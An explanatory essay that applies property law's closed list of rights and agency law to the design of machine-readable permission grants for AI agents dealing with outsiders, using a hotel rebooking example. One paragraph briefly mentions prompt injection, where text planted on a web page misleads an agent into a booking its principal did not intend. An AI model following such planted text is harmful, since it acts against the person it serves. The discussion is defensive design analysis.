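# Standard permission forms for AI agents that deal with strangers

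## What must a stranger know before dealing with an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal for someone with little step-by-step supervision. It can search websites, fill in forms, send messages and make payments. Some tasks need only the user's consent, but many useful ones also need an outsider's cooperation, such as a shop accepting an order, a bank releasing money or a clinic handing over a record. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The *relying party* is the outsider who must decide whether to accept the agent's claim to authority.

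Suppose a traveller has booked a room for 12 March at a hotel where she has never stayed. She then tells her agent to move the stay back a week. The agent sends the hotel a request to cancel the booking and make a new one for up to 400 euros. The hotel's staff have never dealt with this agent, and they know only the traveller's name and card number. If they wrongly refuse, they annoy a guest and may lose a sale. If they wrongly accept, she may arrive on 12 March to find somebody else in her room, or she may dispute the new charge.

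Before acting, the hotel needs to know:

- who the principal is, and in particular whether she is the person who made the booking;
- whether this agent acts for her, since anyone who has seen the confirmation email could set up an agent and claim as much;
- what the agent may do (authority to book a room is not authority to cancel one, and a spending limit of 400 euros leaves open whether the agent may also forfeit a deposit);
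- whether the authority is still in force, because she may have changed her mind an hour ago;
- who bears the loss if one of these answers turns out to be wrong.

In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic merchants, Birch (2026) breaks the shop's problem into three questions: who the agent is, who its principal is, and whether the principal really gave the instruction. The hotel's list adds time and loss. Loss is the only item on the list that the hotel can't look up as a fact. Law and contract decide who pays for it, and a credential can at most supply the evidence.

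### Identity, authority and proof

Security engineers separate authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorisation, which determines what that person may do. A receptionist who checks the passport of a guest's brother learns who he is, but not whether he may cancel the guest's room. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The login is genuine but carries no information about the agent's limits, so the portal treats it as the doctor's own and opens every patient record, including a video that the text-only agent cannot process. The agent then produces a diagnosis from incomplete evidence, and the doctor trusts it.

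The hotel needs a *grant*, which is a signed, machine-readable statement of what the principal has authorised the agent to do. To sign it, the traveller's device uses a secret key to compute a long number from the exact text of the grant. The device also publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the number fits both the text and the key. If someone changes 400 to 4,000 in the grant, the check fails.

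Even when a signature is valid, the hotel may not know whose key made it. Somebody has to vouch for the link between the key and a person, usually an *issuer*, an organisation that checks identities and signs statements about them. A program sends these signed statements with its request as *tokens*, which are small packets of data. South and colleagues propose three tokens, building on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind most "log in with" buttons. An identity provider issues a token about the user, and a second token describes the agent. The user then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do. The hotel's software can check that all three are consistent before it acts.

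A grant's *scope* is the set of actions and resources it covers. In the traveller's case, the actions are cancelling and booking, and the resources are one reservation and a sum of money. Her agent might pass part of the job to a second agent that specialises in hotels. Under a rule called *attenuation*, each delegation may narrow the authority passed on but never widen it, so the second agent may receive a limit of 300 euros but not 500. If the second agent contacts the hotel, the hotel has to check every delegation back to the traveller.

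The hotel must know whether a grant is still valid. If the grant carries an expiry date, the hotel can check it without contacting anyone. *Revocation*, the withdrawal of a grant before it expires, is harder to detect because the agent's copy looks the same after the traveller changes her mind. The hotel must check an up-to-date source, such as a web address named in the grant, and decide what to do if that source does not respond. Earlier expiry dates reduce the problem but require more frequent renewals.

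### A shared format is not a shared meaning

Even when all of this machinery works, the hotel can still misunderstand the traveller. A message format specifies where each item goes, such as the agent's identifier, the permitted actions and the signature, but not what the items mean. If the action field contains "cancel" and the limit field contains "400 EUR", it is still unclear whether "cancel" includes accepting a cancellation fee, whether the 400 euros is per night or for the whole stay, and whether it covers the tourist tax. Two hotels could read the same valid grant with the same software and, in good faith, charge the traveller different amounts.

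The *permission vocabulary* supplies what the format leaves out. It is the set of terms that people use to write grants, together with the agreed meanings. A *closed vocabulary* lets its users combine the listed terms but not add their own. An *open vocabulary* lets any issuer of grants add terms. Here is an invented grant for the hotel that uses only listed terms:

```
principal    guest on booking 88213
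agent        agent 7F3
may          CANCEL-BOOKING   booking 88213, fee up to EUR 50
             MAKE-BOOKING     this hotel, 19-21 March,
                              total with taxes up to EUR 400
valid until  10 March, 18:00
```

And here is one with a condition that the traveller wrote herself:

```
principal    guest on booking 88213
agent        agent 7F3
may          CANCEL-BOOKING   booking 88213, fee up to EUR 50
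             MAKE-BOOKING     this hotel, 19-21 March,
                              total with taxes up to EUR 400
only if      the new room is as quiet as the one I am giving up
valid until  10 March, 18:00
```

With the listed terms, the hotel has its reservation system programmed once to recognise CANCEL-BOOKING and MAKE-BOOKING, and each later grant takes a fraction of a second to process. But the list has no term for noise, which the traveller cares about, so she must either authorise more than she wants or keep the decision for herself. How much such omissions matter depends on the list. Both sample grants, for instance, would let the agent cancel the old room and then find no new one under 400 euros. A well-made list would probably include a term for exchanging one booking for another, so that the cancellation takes effect only if the new booking succeeds, but no list is likely to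 have a term for "as quiet as".

The custom condition leaves the hotel to work out what the traveller meant, find out which rooms are quiet, and accept the risk of being wrong. This requires a member of staff, or a program capable of the judgement. If the new room faces a tram line, she may say that she never authorised the booking. The hotel can telephone her, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent. It can also refuse the grant, and then the agent can't make the booking, however carefully she worded the condition.

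She can get round the closed list by telling her own agent about the noise and leaving it out of the grant, since nothing limits what a principal may tell her agent privately. The agent would ask about the rooms and choose accordingly. But the hotel, as the relying party, can enforce only the limits it can read, so it could no longer act as a second check. If the agent forgot the instruction, or if text planted on a web page misled it (an attack called prompt injection), the hotel would see a grant that covered the booking and go ahead.

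An open vocabulary can use precise terms instead of plain English. An issuer could add a maximum noise level in decibels, for example, and publish its definition. The hotel's program could read the field but still wouldn't be able to act on a term it hadn't been built to handle. A closed vocabulary could contain thousands of terms, and learning them would itself be a burden.

### The case for delegation that outsiders can check

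South and colleagues argued in January 2025 that an outsider should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has given it the permissions it needs. They objected that existing controls are one-sided. A user can instruct an agent to keep to a budget, and the company that runs the agent can block certain websites, but the service at the other end doesn't learn the limits in either case. In their example of a flight purchase, the user could give the agent her card details and ask it to be careful, but she would then be relying entirely on the agent. They would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit.

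They expected outsiders to benefit too. When a hospital's agent settles claims with an insurer's agent, an impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name, and an insurer worried about impostors could reject valid ones. Websites that now block all automated visitors could admit those that an identifiable person is responsible for. They noted that when there is a loss, the law may already hold a principal to whatever a reasonable outsider would believe the agent was authorised to do. Permissions that a machine can check would make liability depend less on how the agent's authority appeared to the outsider.

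They judged plain-language instructions too ambiguous to serve alone as a security mechanism, and recommended structured rules about resources as the foundation for expressing scope. They also conceded that structured rules suit open-ended tasks badly, grow long, and often need rewriting for each new system. To address this, they proposed that the user write what she wants in ordinary words, have a language model turn it into formal rules, and review the result. They admitted that the model may mistranslate and that she may not notice.

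South and colleagues illustrated this design with worked examples but did not test how often users or outsiders misread the resulting rules. The hotel's difficulty also partly remains, because a structured rule can still contain a term that the hotel has never seen. Their conclusion lists standard scope definitions for common agent tasks as future work. Later that year, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) made the demand more specific in *Position*, a version for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They wrote that outsiders must be able to verify the principal and "the precise scope of that delegation". They also observed that existing prototypes mostly handled authentication and basic permissions, and often relied on a one-time approval in the browser.

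Birch found a similar gap in October 2026. Card networks now register shopping agents and are building ways to trace a payment to the customer's consent. Birch points out that registration shows a merchant that a network knows the agent, but does not by itself provide portable, legally recognised proof of who the principal is and what she authorised.

### How often agents now deal with outsiders

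Agents still place a very small share of orders, though nobody seems to know exactly how small. Ndidi Oteh, who runs the consultancy Accenture Song, put the share below 1% of American purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026 and thought it could reach 10% the next year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a far lower figure, about one Black Friday order in 6,150. Larger numbers in the news tend to measure something other than orders. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a 91% rise in AI traffic to American shops, but this counts visits, and most people who arrive from a chatbot still do their own buying.

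Agents are placing far more orders than they did a year ago. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a report by the fraud-prevention company Forter, tracks orders at the merchants Forter serves. Between 26 and 30 November 2026, agents placed 197 times as many orders there as in the 2025 peak season, though from a tiny base. The average agent order was 218 dollars, against 98 dollars for direct purchases. Travel orders averaged 509 dollars over the previous three months, so the hotel's 400 euros is an ordinary sum. Much of the recent rise comes from Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set one up within about six weeks, and that shopping was the most common use.

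How these agents buy matters more here than how many there are. In the week of 23 November, 80% of the agent orders that Forter saw went through shops' ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a person would. The other 20% went through a commerce protocol, in which the shop's system deals with the agent directly. The ordinary pages' share had been 15% in early September, before the arrival of Muse, which uses them. An ordinary checkout form has no field for a grant, so in most of these sales the shop probably sees a name, an address and a working card, and infers the agent's authority from those. That may be enough to sell a pair of shoes, but it is weak evidence that a customer wants her hotel room cancelled.

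PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that merchants have responded to outside agents in different ways, and that Amazon blocks them altogether. Meta expects agents to stop imitating human shoppers, and Osmonbekov reports that the company is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on a standard for dealings between customers' agents and businesses' agents. The people who write such standards must decide which terms a grant of authority may contain and who may add to them. Property law has long faced a similar choice. Under the *numerus clausus* ("the number is closed") principle, it enforces as property only rights built from a limited list of forms. Should the authority that an AI agent shows to strangers also come in a small, fixed set of forms that they already know, or in whatever terms each principal writes?

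## Why does property law limit the kinds of rights people can create?

Two people can put almost any promise into a contract, because a contract binds only the people who make it. A property right also binds people who never agreed to it. If a landowner leases a field to a neighbour for ten years and then sells the farm, the buyer has to let the neighbour stay. If the landowner has only promised to buy the neighbour's hay, the buyer of the farm can ignore the promise. Writing that the hay promise binds every future owner wouldn't change this, because under the numerus clausus principle only rights on a recognised list can bind future owners.

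This restriction is odd because economists usually expect the law to allow an unusual arrangement when both the buyer and the seller want it. In 2000, the American law professors Merrill and Smith offered an economic explanation in *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property*, and most of the later debate starts from it.

For land in England and America, the main entries on the list are outright ownership, ownership that ends if a stated event happens, ownership for a lifetime, and the lease. Others cover co-ownership, rights of way and restrictions on what a neighbour may build. Bernard Rudden, a comparative lawyer whom Merrill and Smith cite, found fewer than a dozen kinds of property right in every non-feudal legal system he knew. American law has rather more, depending on how one counts. People still have a good deal of freedom within the list. They can sell a plot of any shape at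 any price, and they can make ownership depend on an event such as a child turning twenty-one.

### An ironworks and a granddaughter

In the English case of *Keppell v. Bailey* (1834), the buyers of an ironworks had promised, for themselves and every later owner, to take all their limestone from one quarry and carry it on one railway. After the ironworks changed hands, the court held that the promise bound the people who had made it but not later owners. Lord Brougham, the judge, saw no harm in letting people bind themselves however they liked. But he thought that if they could also attach whatever rights and duties they invented to land, it would "hardly be possible to know what rights the acquisition of any parcel conferred".

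*Johnson v. Whiton* (1893) concerned the will of Royal Whiton, who had left land to his granddaughter Sarah "and her heirs on her father's side". Massachusetts inheritance rules ordinarily let land pass from one side of a family to the other, which Whiton evidently wanted to prevent. Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the court, held that nobody could create a new kind of inheritance, so Sarah received the land outright, without the restriction.

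Holmes worried that the restriction would leave the owners unable to give a buyer clear title for generations. Merrill and Smith don't think this worry can be the whole reason for limiting the forms of property. Whiton could have left the land to Sarah for her lifetime and then to her heirs on her father's side. A court would have enforced that gift because both parts are standard forms, but a buyer would still have faced many possible claimants. Property law also lets any number of people own a thing together, which would be strange if the aim were to keep ownership in few hands. Merrill and Smith think Brougham's remark about knowing what one is buying came closer to the reason.

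The list does change. English judges added a new kind of restriction on land in 1848, and American state legislatures added the condominium in the 1960s. But courts almost always refuse to recognise a newly invented form.

### The watch and the other ninety-nine owners

Merrill and Smith develop Brougham's remark with an example. A hundred people each own a watch, and one of them, A, wants to sell B the right to use his watch on Mondays. If this is only a contract, outsiders can ignore it. If A sells the watch, B can sue A but can't demand the watch from its new owner.

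Now suppose that A could create a Monday right that bound everyone. If people heard that somebody had sold the right to use a watch on Mondays, but not who, anyone buying any watch would have to ask whether the sale included the right to use it every day. A cautious buyer might also wonder about ways of dividing the rights to a watch that nobody has tried yet.

Merrill and Smith suppose that the Monday right is worth 10 dollars to A and adds 1 dollar to the cost of checking each of the hundred watches. The owners as a group spend 100 dollars so that A can gain 10, a net loss of 90. But A bears only 1 dollar of that cost, so he gains 9 dollars and makes the sale. He would create any right worth more than 1 dollar to him, even though the group gains only if the right is worth more than 100.

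People who later buy A's own watch have to work out what they are getting, but they need little protection because they pay less for it. Suppose a buyer would pay 200 dollars for an ordinary watch, but takes off 30 for the lost Mondays and 5 for the trouble of reading A's agreement with B. A can then expect only 165 dollars when he sells, so he has reason to charge B at least 35 for the Mondays. A may misjudge these amounts, but the law generally leaves people free to make bad bargains with their own belongings.

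Nobody compensates E, who owns a different watch. She owns hers on Mondays too, but a buyer can't tell by looking, so he spends a dollar on checking and offers her a dollar less. A has no reason to consider that loss when making the deal with B. A watch repairer has to check too, because he needs to know whose instructions to follow. The other owners would save money if they jointly paid A 10 dollars to drop the idea, but organising ninety-nine people would cost more than it saved. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a deal an externality. Merrill and Smith liken this one to the delay that each extra driver causes on a crowded road.

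The argument also explains why the law standardises some features of property and leaves others alone. A buyer can see a watch's size and brand, so variety in these features makes little extra work for outsiders. But a buyer can't tell by looking at a watch that someone else owns the right to use it on Mondays.

### How many forms should there be?

If checking were the only cost, lawmakers should allow one form of property, outright ownership, and abolish the rest. Then nobody could rent a flat. Merrill and Smith therefore set two costs against each other. *Measurement cost* is what it costs an outsider to find out what a right contains, and *frustration cost* is what people lose when the permitted forms don't fit what they want to do. Adding the cost of running the system, lawmakers should choose the number of forms, *n*, that makes this total as small as possible:

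```
total cost(n) = measurement(n) + frustration(n) + administration(n)
```

In the model, lawmakers adopt the simplest and most useful forms first. Outright ownership serves nearly everybody, and leases serve a great many people. A tenth or fifteenth form helps only a few, so each addition removes less frustration than the one before it. Each addition also costs more to learn and check, because the later forms are more complicated and fewer transactions share the fixed cost of learning them. Lawmakers should stop when the next form would cost more than it saves. Some invented figures show the pattern:

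| Form added | Frustration cost removed | Measurement and administration cost added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Second | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Third | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Fourth | 15 | 40 | −25 |

The best number of forms here is three. Anything that makes checking easier, such as a land register, raises that number, and so does a greater need for variety. Merrill and Smith use this need for variety to explain the freedom of contract law. People want far more kinds of bargain than ways of owning things, so it is useful to have more forms of contract than of property.

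Merrill and Smith claim only that a limited list of property forms comes closer to the best number than allowing a single form or letting people invent forms without limit. They don't say what the best number is, or that the present list contains the right forms. They have no measurements for either side of the trade-off, so a lawmaker could use their model to decide what to compare but would have to find the figures elsewhere.

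### How a short list can express a great deal

Landlords and tenants used to agree on leases "for the duration of the war". English and American courts recognise four types of lease: one that runs for a fixed term, one that renews every month or year, one that lasts as long as both sides wish, and one that covers a tenant who stays on after the lease has ended. A fixed term needs a definite end date, and wars don't have one. Most courts therefore treated the wartime lease as one that renews periodically or one that either side can end at will, so the tenant might have to leave before the war ended.

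A good lawyer would have written a fifty-year lease that ends early if the war ends first. This combines two standard pieces, a fixed term and a condition that cuts it short. Most wars end within fifty years, so the tenant would usually get what he wanted. Some commentators take this as proof that the rule is an empty formality, since anyone who knows the technique can avoid it.

Merrill and Smith reply that the standard wording is easier for a stranger to read. If the lease runs for ten years or until the war ends, whichever comes first, a stranger knows the longest it can last. People may still argue about whether the war ended with the armistice, the demobilisation or the peace treaty, but less depends on the answer, and the tenant can stay until somebody settles the argument. If the lease is instead "for the duration of the war", a stranger can't even be sure what type of lease it is,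 because courts have disagreed.

People can also combine the pieces repeatedly. A tenant can sublet, the subtenant can sublet again, and any number of people can share any of these interests. Merrill and Smith compare this to a language, in which a limited vocabulary and some rules of grammar produce endlessly many sentences. The number of forms therefore understates what people can do with them. Combining forms also weakens the case for custom ones, since a closed list frustrates people only to the extent that the best available combination falls short of what they wanted.

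That difference is smaller for some people than for others. Royal Whiton could have got what he wanted with better wording. Merrill and Smith accept that the list favours people with good legal advice. They compare the extra trouble of planning an unusual arrangement to a pollution tax, because it discourages people from burdening everyone else with rights that are hard to understand. But this extra trouble falls hardest on people who don't know the standard wording, whereas a pollution tax falls hardest on those who pollute most. That is a good reason to put the common combinations on the list ready-made.

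### Would public notice be enough?

Richard Epstein, a libertarian legal scholar, argued in 1982 that the law should drop the list for servitudes, which are rights over someone else's land, such as a right of way or a ban on building. As Merrill and Smith report his argument, people should be free to create any servitude they like as long as they record it in a public register, where buyers could see what they would be taking on. Owners would have reason to avoid strange restrictions because these would lower the land's sale price. Courts would only have to interpret what people had written and fill any gaps.

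Merrill and Smith accept that the price of a plot will reflect the restrictions on it. But they argue that a notice of those restrictions still takes work to read, that searching a register can be slow and error-prone, and that this work grows for everyone once the register may contain any kind of right. When an owner puts an unusual servitude on his plot, its price reflects the confusion about that plot but not the confusion the servitude adds for people checking other plots.

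How well Merrill and Smith's answer works depends on the register. If each plot has its own page and every restriction appears there, the buyer of an unrestricted plot finds no restrictions on its page, and strange entries on other pages don't affect him. He pays for a search, but he would need one anyway to check for an ordinary mortgage. The answer works much better when a buyer can't be sure that his search of the register has found everything, and best for things that have no register, such as watches.

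### Is the difficulty one of number or of proof?

Hansmann and Kraakman (2001), in *Property, Contract, and Verifiability*, agree that outsiders' information costs explain the restrictions on property rights. But they think Merrill and Smith are wrong about where those costs arise, and that the comparison with language supports their objection. Adding a word to the dictionary doesn't harm a speaker who never uses it. Similarly, two people who want to transfer outright ownership, and who know that lawyers call it a "fee simple", needn't care whether the law also recognises a "fee tail". Contract law seems to support this, since its standard terms are no less useful for being offered alongside unlimited custom ones.

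Merrill and Smith partly anticipated this, since they admit that people coin words all the time without much harm, but they think property forms are more like weights and measures. An American company that starts selling by the kilogram causes its customers some inconvenience. A company that defines its own "pound" as 1.2 ordinary pounds gives customers reason to doubt what every other seller means by the word. A new term is fairly harmless if nobody can mistake it for an old one, but a watch sold without the right to use it on Mondays looks the same as any other watch.

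Hansmann and Kraakman see proof as the main difficulty. Suppose a painter sells a canvas to a collector but keeps the right to stop anyone from altering it, and the collector later sells it to a dealer. The painter needs to know that the dealer has heard about her right, the dealer needs to know that what he has heard is accurate, and a judge may have to establish what each of them understood. A signed contract provides this proof between the painter and the collector, but the dealer has signed nothing with the painter. The law therefore needs a *verification rule*, which sets what evidence of a right is enough to bind people who did not create it.

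The simplest verification rule is that whoever possesses a thing has every right in it. This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't allow for leases or secured loans, and it gives the victim of a theft no claim to the stolen property, so every legal system has had to add other rules.

### Seven ways to protect a painting

Hansmann and Kraakman illustrate the other possible rules by listing the ways a legal system could treat the painter's power to prevent alterations, which lawyers call the right of integrity. The table gives the law as they described it in 2001.

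| Regime | What binds a later owner of the painting | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no right | Nothing, and even a signed promise to the artist has no effect | Apparently nowhere |
| Fixed, compulsory right | The general law, which the artist can't sign away | France |
| Right by contract only | The owner's own agreement | Most American states before 1990 |
| Presumed right, personal waiver | The general law, unless the artist has excused this owner for this alteration | Italy |
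| Right by label | A symbol on the work | No known example |
| Presumed right, transferable waiver | The general law, unless a written waiver comes with the work | England, and the United States from 1990 |
| Right by register | An entry in a public register, whether or not the owner has read it | Hypothetical |

The fixed regimes are the least flexible but the easiest to check, because anyone who knows the general law knows everyone's rights. If the law enforces the right only by contract, an artist can ask for any terms she likes, but those terms bind only people who agree to them.

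An artist could take contract law further by making the first buyer promise to leave the work alone and to resell it only to someone who makes her the same promise, with a penalty of half the sale price for breaking it. She could also attach a notice to the back of the canvas. In the early 1970s, a New York lawyer promoted a similar contract to give artists a share of the price each time their work was resold. But one careless or dishonest seller can break this chain of promises.

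Instead of using a chain of contracts, the artist can label the work with a symbol that has a fixed legal meaning. American authors long secured copyright in much the same way, by printing © on their work. A symbol takes far less effort than a series of contracts, but it is weaker evidence because a buyer may overlook it or not know what it means, and a seller can scrape it off.

A label can show strangers that someone else has a claim to a piece of property without including the terms. The ancient Greeks marked mortgaged land with a heavy stone, and a leased airliner often carries a plaque that identifies it as leased. In both cases, a stranger has to look in a separate contract to find out what the claim is. Similarly, an entry in an American register of secured loans names the lender and describes the property, while the loan contract holds the detailed terms.

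To choose between these regimes, Hansmann and Kraakman sort the costs by who bears them:

- *User costs* fall on people who want the right, such as an artist who has to negotiate a contract or attach a label.
- *Nonuser costs* fall on people who don't want it but have to make sure that it is absent, such as a collector who inspects an unlabelled painting.
- *System costs* are the general costs of the regime, such as teaching the public what the label means or keeping a register.

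Moving from contracts to labels lowers user costs and raises the other two. The move is worth making only if

```
fall in user costs + rise in the value of the property
    >  rise in nonuser costs + rise in system costs
```

In an invented example, a labelling scheme costs 50,000 dollars a year to publicise and run, and it adds 1 dollar of checking to each of 100,000 sales of unlabelled work a year. Nonuser and system costs therefore rise by 150,000 dollars a year. If each use of the label leaves the artist and the buyer together 50 dollars better off, the benefits exceed these costs once artists use it more than 3,000 times a year. A right that few people want may fail this test even if it is valuable to them.

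### A closed list of open classes

Hansmann and Kraakman also dispute Merrill and Smith's account of the list itself. If each extra form were a little more burdensome than the last, we would expect lawmakers to recognise a handful of exactly defined forms for each type of property. Hansmann and Kraakman found hardly any examples of this. In a few cases, such as the French right of integrity, the law imposes a single standard right. Much more often it recognises a class of rights, such as mortgages or leases, and lets people write their own terms within the class. The closed list in the civil codes of continental Europe consists of about a dozen such classes.

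One explanation for why rights in land can include custom terms is that a buyer already has to find out whether anyone else has a claim on the land. On this argument, letting those claims contain custom terms adds little to the work of searching.

This seems too quick, because a buyer who finds a claim must still understand it, and reading forty pages of unusual mortgage terms may take longer than searching the register. But Merrill and Smith's own reasoning about prices answers this objection. Every buyer has to search, even when the property has no claims on it, whereas only someone who wants the mortgaged property has to read the mortgage, and he can offer a lower price to make up for the effort. The two theories are therefore more compatible than their proponents suggest. The law has good reason to standardise whatever everybody must check, but much less reason to standardise terms that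 concern only people who have chosen to deal with the burdened property.

Render (2013), in *Complexity in Property*, doubts that proof can explain why the law has a list of permitted rights. Registration rules exist separately from the list, and some rights on the list bind people who had no warning of them. For example, if a seller who owns land only for her lifetime claims to sell it outright, the buyer gets it only for the seller's lifetime. If lawmakers were mainly concerned with proof, they could require that a right be registered before it passes, and then let people invent whatever rights they wished. Epstein wanted something close to this, but most property law does not work that way.

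Render also responds to the legal scholars Joseph Singer and Avihay Dorfman, who had questioned whether limiting the forms makes property any simpler when people can fill them in so freely. Their doubt applies to both theories. For example, an owner may give land away until a named politician wins an election, and the buyer of an American house may have to read a long set of rules from the homeowners' association. Render answers with a hypothetical sale that requires the buyer to hold a monthly service at the grave of the seller's poodle in the front garden. A restriction can bind later owners only if it concerns the use of the land. This one doesn't, so it binds only the buyer who agreed to it. The requirements for each form therefore exclude some odd content too.

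Render also counts every combination of forms, such as ownership subject to a right of way, as a separate form, and considers the resulting list manageable. Merrill and Smith call the number of combinations potentially infinite, which seems the more natural way to count. The standard forms still give a buyer a limited set of questions to ask.

### Does an extra form cost outsiders anything?

All of this assumes that unusual rights burden outsiders in some way. Rudden considered that explanation in 1987 and was not convinced. According to Merrill and Smith, he thought the freedom to make contracts left the limits on property with little purpose, and concluded that the reason for them remained a mystery.

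Merrill and Smith reply that contracts can't do everything. A developer who wants every house on an estate painted beige might manage it by contract if each buyer had to get the same promise from the next. But no owner could sign a contract with every person who might one day trespass. This explains why people need some rights that bind strangers, but not why the list of such rights should be short. To explain that, Merrill and Smith still need the checking costs in the watch example.

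Schroeder and Carlson (2025) dispute those costs in *Property and Information*. A careful buyer already has to investigate the seller's title, because the watch might be stolen or the seller might only be renting it. Schroeder and Carlson doubt that the possibility of a Monday right would add much to that work. They also looked for a court that had refused to enforce a time-share in a watch and found none, but they did find a business that sold one. The business is weak evidence, because it supplied a changing selection of luxury watches for an annual fee. That sounds like an ordinary rental contract, which Merrill and Smith do not object to.

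Schroeder and Carlson make the better point that buyers check for Monday rights because such rights might exist. If the law allows them, buyers will check even if A never sells his Mondays, so his sale can't have caused the hundred-dollar cost.

This makes the arithmetic of the watch example wrong, but the example can be repaired. The 100 dollars is the cost of *allowing* Monday rights, so we should compare it with the total gain to everyone who would use them. If A is the only one, the group loses 90 dollars, as before. If twenty owners would each gain 10 dollars, the group ends up 100 dollars better off. The repaired example looks a lot like Hansmann and Kraakman's test, in which a new right has to be worth its cost across everyone who uses it and everyone who has to check for it.

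Neither pair shows how large the checking cost is. A ban would make sense in many cases if checking cost a dollar per watch, but in very few if it cost a cent. Render's example from the financial crisis of 2007 is closer to evidence. Banks had sold investors contracts whose value depended on large pools of mortgages. Buyer and seller could write the terms of each contract to suit themselves, so investors had trouble comparing contracts, and Render blames this for much of their failure to see the risks. This suggests that custom terms can be costly even in contracts, once strangers trade them. But the risks also depended on thousands of borrowers' jobs, debts and health, and standard wording would not have made those facts easier to collect.

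Schroeder and Carlson deny that the numerus clausus exists as a legal rule. *Keppell* and *Johnson* are hard to explain on that view, though Merrill and Smith themselves admit that American courts rarely mention the principle. Pomeroy (2024), in *The Shape of Property*, makes a more limited objection. If judges weighed the burden of information on outsiders, they would do so throughout property law, and Pomeroy finds the rest of property law too haphazard for that to be true. Dorfman (2010), in *Property and Collective Undertaking*, bases the closed list on democratic self-government rather than economics. People who invent a property right create duties for others, and Dorfman sees the list as a limit on such private law-making.

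### Which disagreements matter for a permission vocabulary?

Someone designing a permission vocabulary for AI agents doesn't need to settle the argument about judges' motives. Pomeroy may well be right about how courts decide cases, but a limited list could still save outsiders money. Dorfman's argument is about who has the authority to impose duties on strangers, so it bears more on who should write the list than on how long it should be.

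If Merrill and Smith are right that an unfamiliar term harms people who don't use it, a vocabulary that anyone can extend makes every grant harder to trust, including the plain ones. Hansmann and Kraakman's view implies instead that extra terms are mostly a nuisance to the people who choose them. I think both are right about the cases they have in mind, and that the cases differ in whether a stranger can see the departure from the standard form. Buyers can't see that a watch is being sold without the right to use it on Mondays, so every buyer has to ask, whereas anyone can see an unfamiliar word on a page.

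A designer might therefore allow custom terms and still get much of the benefit of a closed vocabulary, as long as no custom term could go unnoticed among the listed ones or change what they mean. In the hotel example, CANCEL-BOOKING would have to mean the same in every grant, and any extra condition would have to appear where the hotel's software was certain to find it. If an issuer quietly published a private definition of CANCEL-BOOKING, the hotel's software could misread the grant.

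It also matters whether the items on the list have fixed meanings. Merrill and Smith describe building blocks with settled meanings, while Hansmann and Kraakman describe classes whose contents people write for themselves. A permission vocabulary could follow either pattern. It could define "refundable booking" completely, or it could provide a standard heading called "conditions" and let the principal write anything beneath it. Both vocabularies would be closed because nobody could add a heading, but with the second, a hotel would still have to work out what a condition like "as quiet as the one I am giving up" means.

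Property lawyers have argued for a quarter of a century about how much work it takes to check rights, using hypothetical examples about watches. For grants that software reads, it should be possible to measure that work. A hotel chain could process the same thousand requests with and without custom conditions, and record how long each took, how often staff had to step in, and how many bookings went wrong. It could also compare the plain grants in the two batches to see whether custom conditions elsewhere had made them slower to accept.

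## Does the property-law argument apply to delegated authority?

People have to stay off a farmer's land whether or not they have heard of the farmer. A hotel that receives a grant from a traveller's agent has more freedom, because it can take the booking, ask for a different grant, or ignore the request. The economic case for a short list of property forms depends on burdens that outsiders can't escape. For example, if people could sell the right to use a watch on Mondays, buyers would have to ask every watch seller whether Mondays were included. It is much less clear that strangers need the same protection from a grant they can turn down.

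### Between contract and property

Many legal relations fall between contract and ownership. In *The Property/Contract Interface*, Merrill and Smith (2001) studied four institutions that mix the two: leases, secured loans, trusts and bailments. In a bailment, an owner leaves goods, such as a coat in a cloakroom, in someone else's care. Merrill and Smith sorted the relations within each institution by how many people are on the other side and whether anyone could have named those people at the start. They predicted how the law would treat each combination.

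| Who is on the other side | Example | Predicted law |
|---|---|---|
| One known person | A contract between neighbours | The parties write their own terms, and the law fills the gaps |
| Many known people | A firm's standard contract with its customers | Some fixed terms that protect the less informed side |
| One unknown person | Somebody who takes over a tenant's lease | Rules that make the better-informed side disclose what matters |
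| Many unknown people | Ownership of land | Fixed forms that nobody can alter by agreement |

A customer has too little at stake to study a long contract, so Merrill and Smith expect the law to fix some of its terms. A landlord has more at stake but can't investigate an occupant who hasn't been chosen yet, so Merrill and Smith expect the law to make the tenant disclose what matters. The law in all four areas broadly fitted these predictions. But they picked the areas and judged the fit themselves, and explained the exceptions afterwards, so the evidence is only suggestive.

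A grant addressed to one named hotel resembles the contract between neighbours. If the traveller signs a grant for any hotel in Lisbon, only one hotel will rely on it, but nobody knows in advance which one. This grant is closest to the lease, which suggests that she should be allowed to write unusual limits but have to make them obvious. Merrill and Smith also expect more standardisation as the other parties become more numerous and harder to identify. Using software agents therefore favours more standardisation, because an agent can show the same grant to two hundred hotels in a minute.

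### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as brokers, managers and lawyers. An agent's *actual authority* covers what the principal has told the agent to do and whatever the agent reasonably takes that to include. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx 150 dollars, although UPS would have charged 100 and the postal service 75. Because the manager stressed the urgency and set no budget, the assistant probably had authority to choose the most expensive service, and the manager has to cover the cost.

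Under the rule of *apparent authority*, a deal binds the principal if the principal's own words or conduct led the outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. This holds even if the agent had private orders not to make the deal. For instance, a company that gives someone the title of purchasing manager usually has to honour that person's ordinary purchases. An impostor who merely claims to act for the company can't bind it, because the company did nothing to create the belief.

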